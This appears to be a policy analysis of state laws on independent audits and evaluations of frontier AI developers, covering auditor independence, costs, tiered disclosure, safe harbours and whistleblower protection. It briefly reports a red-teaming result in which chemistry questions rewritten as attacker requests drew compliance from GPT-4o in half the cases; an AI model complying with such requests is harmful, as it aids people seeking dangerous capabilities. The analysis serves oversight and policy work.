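- The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". Each will report to the agency and the legislature every year, but not until at least 12 months after the agency designates it, so one designated at the deadline need not report before 2029.
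- AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed, set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require.

Despite its title, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* doesn't describe a requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor. The November report recommends making outside oversight compulsory. It also recommends that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or expertise.

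Massachusetts would require two kinds of outside review. Once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had complied with most of its duties, much as in Illinois. At least every 120 days, an evaluator would assess the models' catastrophic risks. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted versions of its published documents. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

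A developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and also meet the 120-day limit. If it updated the report only every 180 days, it would need about four evaluations a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so four would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

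The real figure could be much higher. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in alone used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided this access free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Evaluators may have no affordable alternative, but they can't easily be independent of a company whose product they need for their work.

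### Are there enough independent evaluators?

Trade groups doubt that anyone is ready to do these reviews. CCIA and SIIA (2026), which represent technology companies, opposed an audit requirement in an earlier Massachusetts bill because of "significant practical and implementation concerns". Opponents of the Illinois law similarly called its audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which describes this argument in *Show Your Work*, calls it weak.

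The Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) accepts that the AI auditing profession doesn't exist yet. Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own rules but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluation groups have that experience, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The article notes that other inspection professions also developed in response to a need. In 1894, for example, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory to test electrical products that were burning down buildings, and it became Underwriters Laboratories.

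A legal requirement gives people a reason to train as auditors, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to do so. Massachusetts would start its evaluations as early as January 2027, which looks too soon for such a new profession. Starting later, or requiring one evaluation a year at first, would probably produce better evaluations.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, raised conflicts of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards of independence. A Massachusetts amendment would bar evaluators from depending financially on the developer and require them to tell the attorney general about their funding and other recent work for the developer. But the developer would still choose and pay them unless the state found another source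 of money. The amendment directs the attorney general to look for one, such as pooled funding, and allows a public rating of evaluators based partly on how often they have found real problems.

New York is trying an approach that avoids fees. A state-funded centre at Binghamton University will test advanced models with the help of more than 80 scientists, who won't need to please a client. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. That excludes the internal models that cause the most concern.

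### Who gets the unredacted findings?

An evaluator with full access may still be unable to report its findings to the officials who could act on them. The Massachusetts amendment would give the attorney general the yearly audit report with the developer's redactions, and it doesn't provide for a fuller copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general request the full report.

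Officials could read the full report on the company's premises to reduce the risk of leaks. Illinois lets developers require this of auditors. Reading on site would be inconvenient, but it would let someone with legal powers see a serious finding before an accident made it public.

Tiered disclosure takes this further by giving each audience a different amount of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed version. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive information, such as how a company is training its next model. Information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports themselves.

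The public doesn't receive the reports under this scheme. Experts could challenge officials who misread a report, but customers and journalists would depend on those experts to speak up, and the experts might be bound by confidentiality. Kolt and colleagues also concede that the tiers overlap. For example, a description of how a developer makes its model behave safely is both safety information that others could learn from and a commercial secret.

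A fixed minimum for public disclosure would make it harder for developers to hide bad results in the confidential tier. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers at least publish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and ideally its scores. They also want to give government institutes access to models without safeguards, so that officials can check the results themselves.

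The researchers' own experiment shows why the minimum should include tests from before and after a developer adds safeguards. They couldn't get models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions to measure the models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A company that published only the knowledge scores would make the two models look equally risky.

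A threshold is informative only if the company can't set it so high that no model will cross it. An outside body therefore needs to set or at least check it.

### Showing that something is missing

Readers can ask about a hidden result only if they know it exists. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for their redactions, but readers can't check those reasons.

The Massachusetts evaluator would have to judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything important, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of each risk. It would also publish its own report within 30 days of giving it to the developer. That would prevent the developer from using a contract to suppress the report, although the developer could still ask for redactions on the permitted grounds.

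Another option is to announce every outside test, even if the results stay private. Where testing is voluntary, this could discourage developers from inviting an evaluator, so public notice works best alongside required testing.

Developers could also publish sensitive figures late or combine them with other companies' figures. A delay gives a company time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn about it, and the public loses little if the delay is short. Combining figures works less well with so few companies. If only two report a total, each can subtract its own number to learn the other's, while the public can't tell which company has the problem. The rounded figures for each company that Charnock and colleagues suggest seem more useful.

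### Protecting people who test or speak

Outside researchers don't need a developer's permission to find a dangerous flaw in a public model, but they may worry that reporting it will get them sued or banned from the service. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary software security, where many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. These companies often also pay for the reports, and Google paid about $12 million in 2024.

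Longpre says researchers who study other AI flaws, such as ways to make a model produce deepfakes or misinformation, mostly lack this protection. Some therefore tell nobody, and others email one company or post the flaw on social media. He proposes a standard report form and a system that would send each report to every affected company, because the same jailbreak often works on several models.

A safe harbour for researchers could also protect someone who uses research as cover for an attack, but companies can limit it to people who avoid harming users and report what they find before publishing it. A greater limitation is that a safe harbour only helps with models outsiders can use, so the public depends on employees for information about internal models.

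California's whistleblower protection covers few of the workers who might report hidden test results. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted (Winshell, 2025). For example, an engineer who discovers a hidden test result may not qualify if they work outside the teams that manage critical risks. The state's November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

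The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228*, the version of the bill that passed, spells out how an employee could win a retaliation case. The employee would need to show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge could also temporarily halt the retaliation, and would have to consider whether the retaliation might scare other staff out of speaking up. But the bill defines covered employees about as narrowly as SB 53 does.

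### What environmental audits suggest about shielding companies

Companies have also asked for protection when they investigate themselves. More than twenty US states, starting with Oregon in 1993, passed laws that protect companies' voluntary environmental audits. Some of these laws make the audit reports privileged. Others grant immunity, which reduces or removes penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects.

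Supporters of these laws expected companies to audit more, but a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in auditing between states with and without them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found more encouraging evidence for immunity. Under a federal programme that cuts fines for companies that report their own violations, facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

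The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A company might report more of the violations it finds without looking for more. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected auditing.

For AI, immunity looks more promising than privilege because a developer must still tell the regulator about a failed safeguard to get a smaller fine, whereas privilege lets it keep the failure secret from everyone outside the company. Immunity should cover only the state's penalties, so that people harmed by the model can still get compensation from the developer.

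An early draft of SB 813 offered developers a different kind of legal protection, which the final law leaves out. If a model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care as long as an approved private organisation had certified the model, though the victim could have argued otherwise. This would have given developers as much reason to look for the most lenient certifier as to invite outside review.

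### Where the rules conflict

Rules that block one way of keeping testing out of public view can make another more attractive. If every capable internal model needs a public risk report and several evaluations a year, a developer has more reason to argue that a model falls just short of being "materially" more capable. It may also drop optional tests to free up resources for the required ones. Lawmakers could limit these effects by requiring a short confidential notice for most internal models and a full evaluation only for the most capable.

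Staff will probably speak more openly to an evaluator who keeps their names and internal messages private, and this may make the model safer. But confidentiality also leaves outsiders with less evidence that the evaluator did the job properly, so the public may have no reason to believe that the model is safer.

Developers are also more reluctant to look for bad results when the state can act on them. California's November report would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, while Massachusetts would let officials do neither on the basis of an evaluation. Developers should therefore be more willing to cooperate with a Massachusetts evaluator, but Massachusetts could do less about what the evaluator found. If California adopts the shutdown power, it will also need to require testing, because developers would have a stronger reason to avoid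 learning that a model is dangerous.
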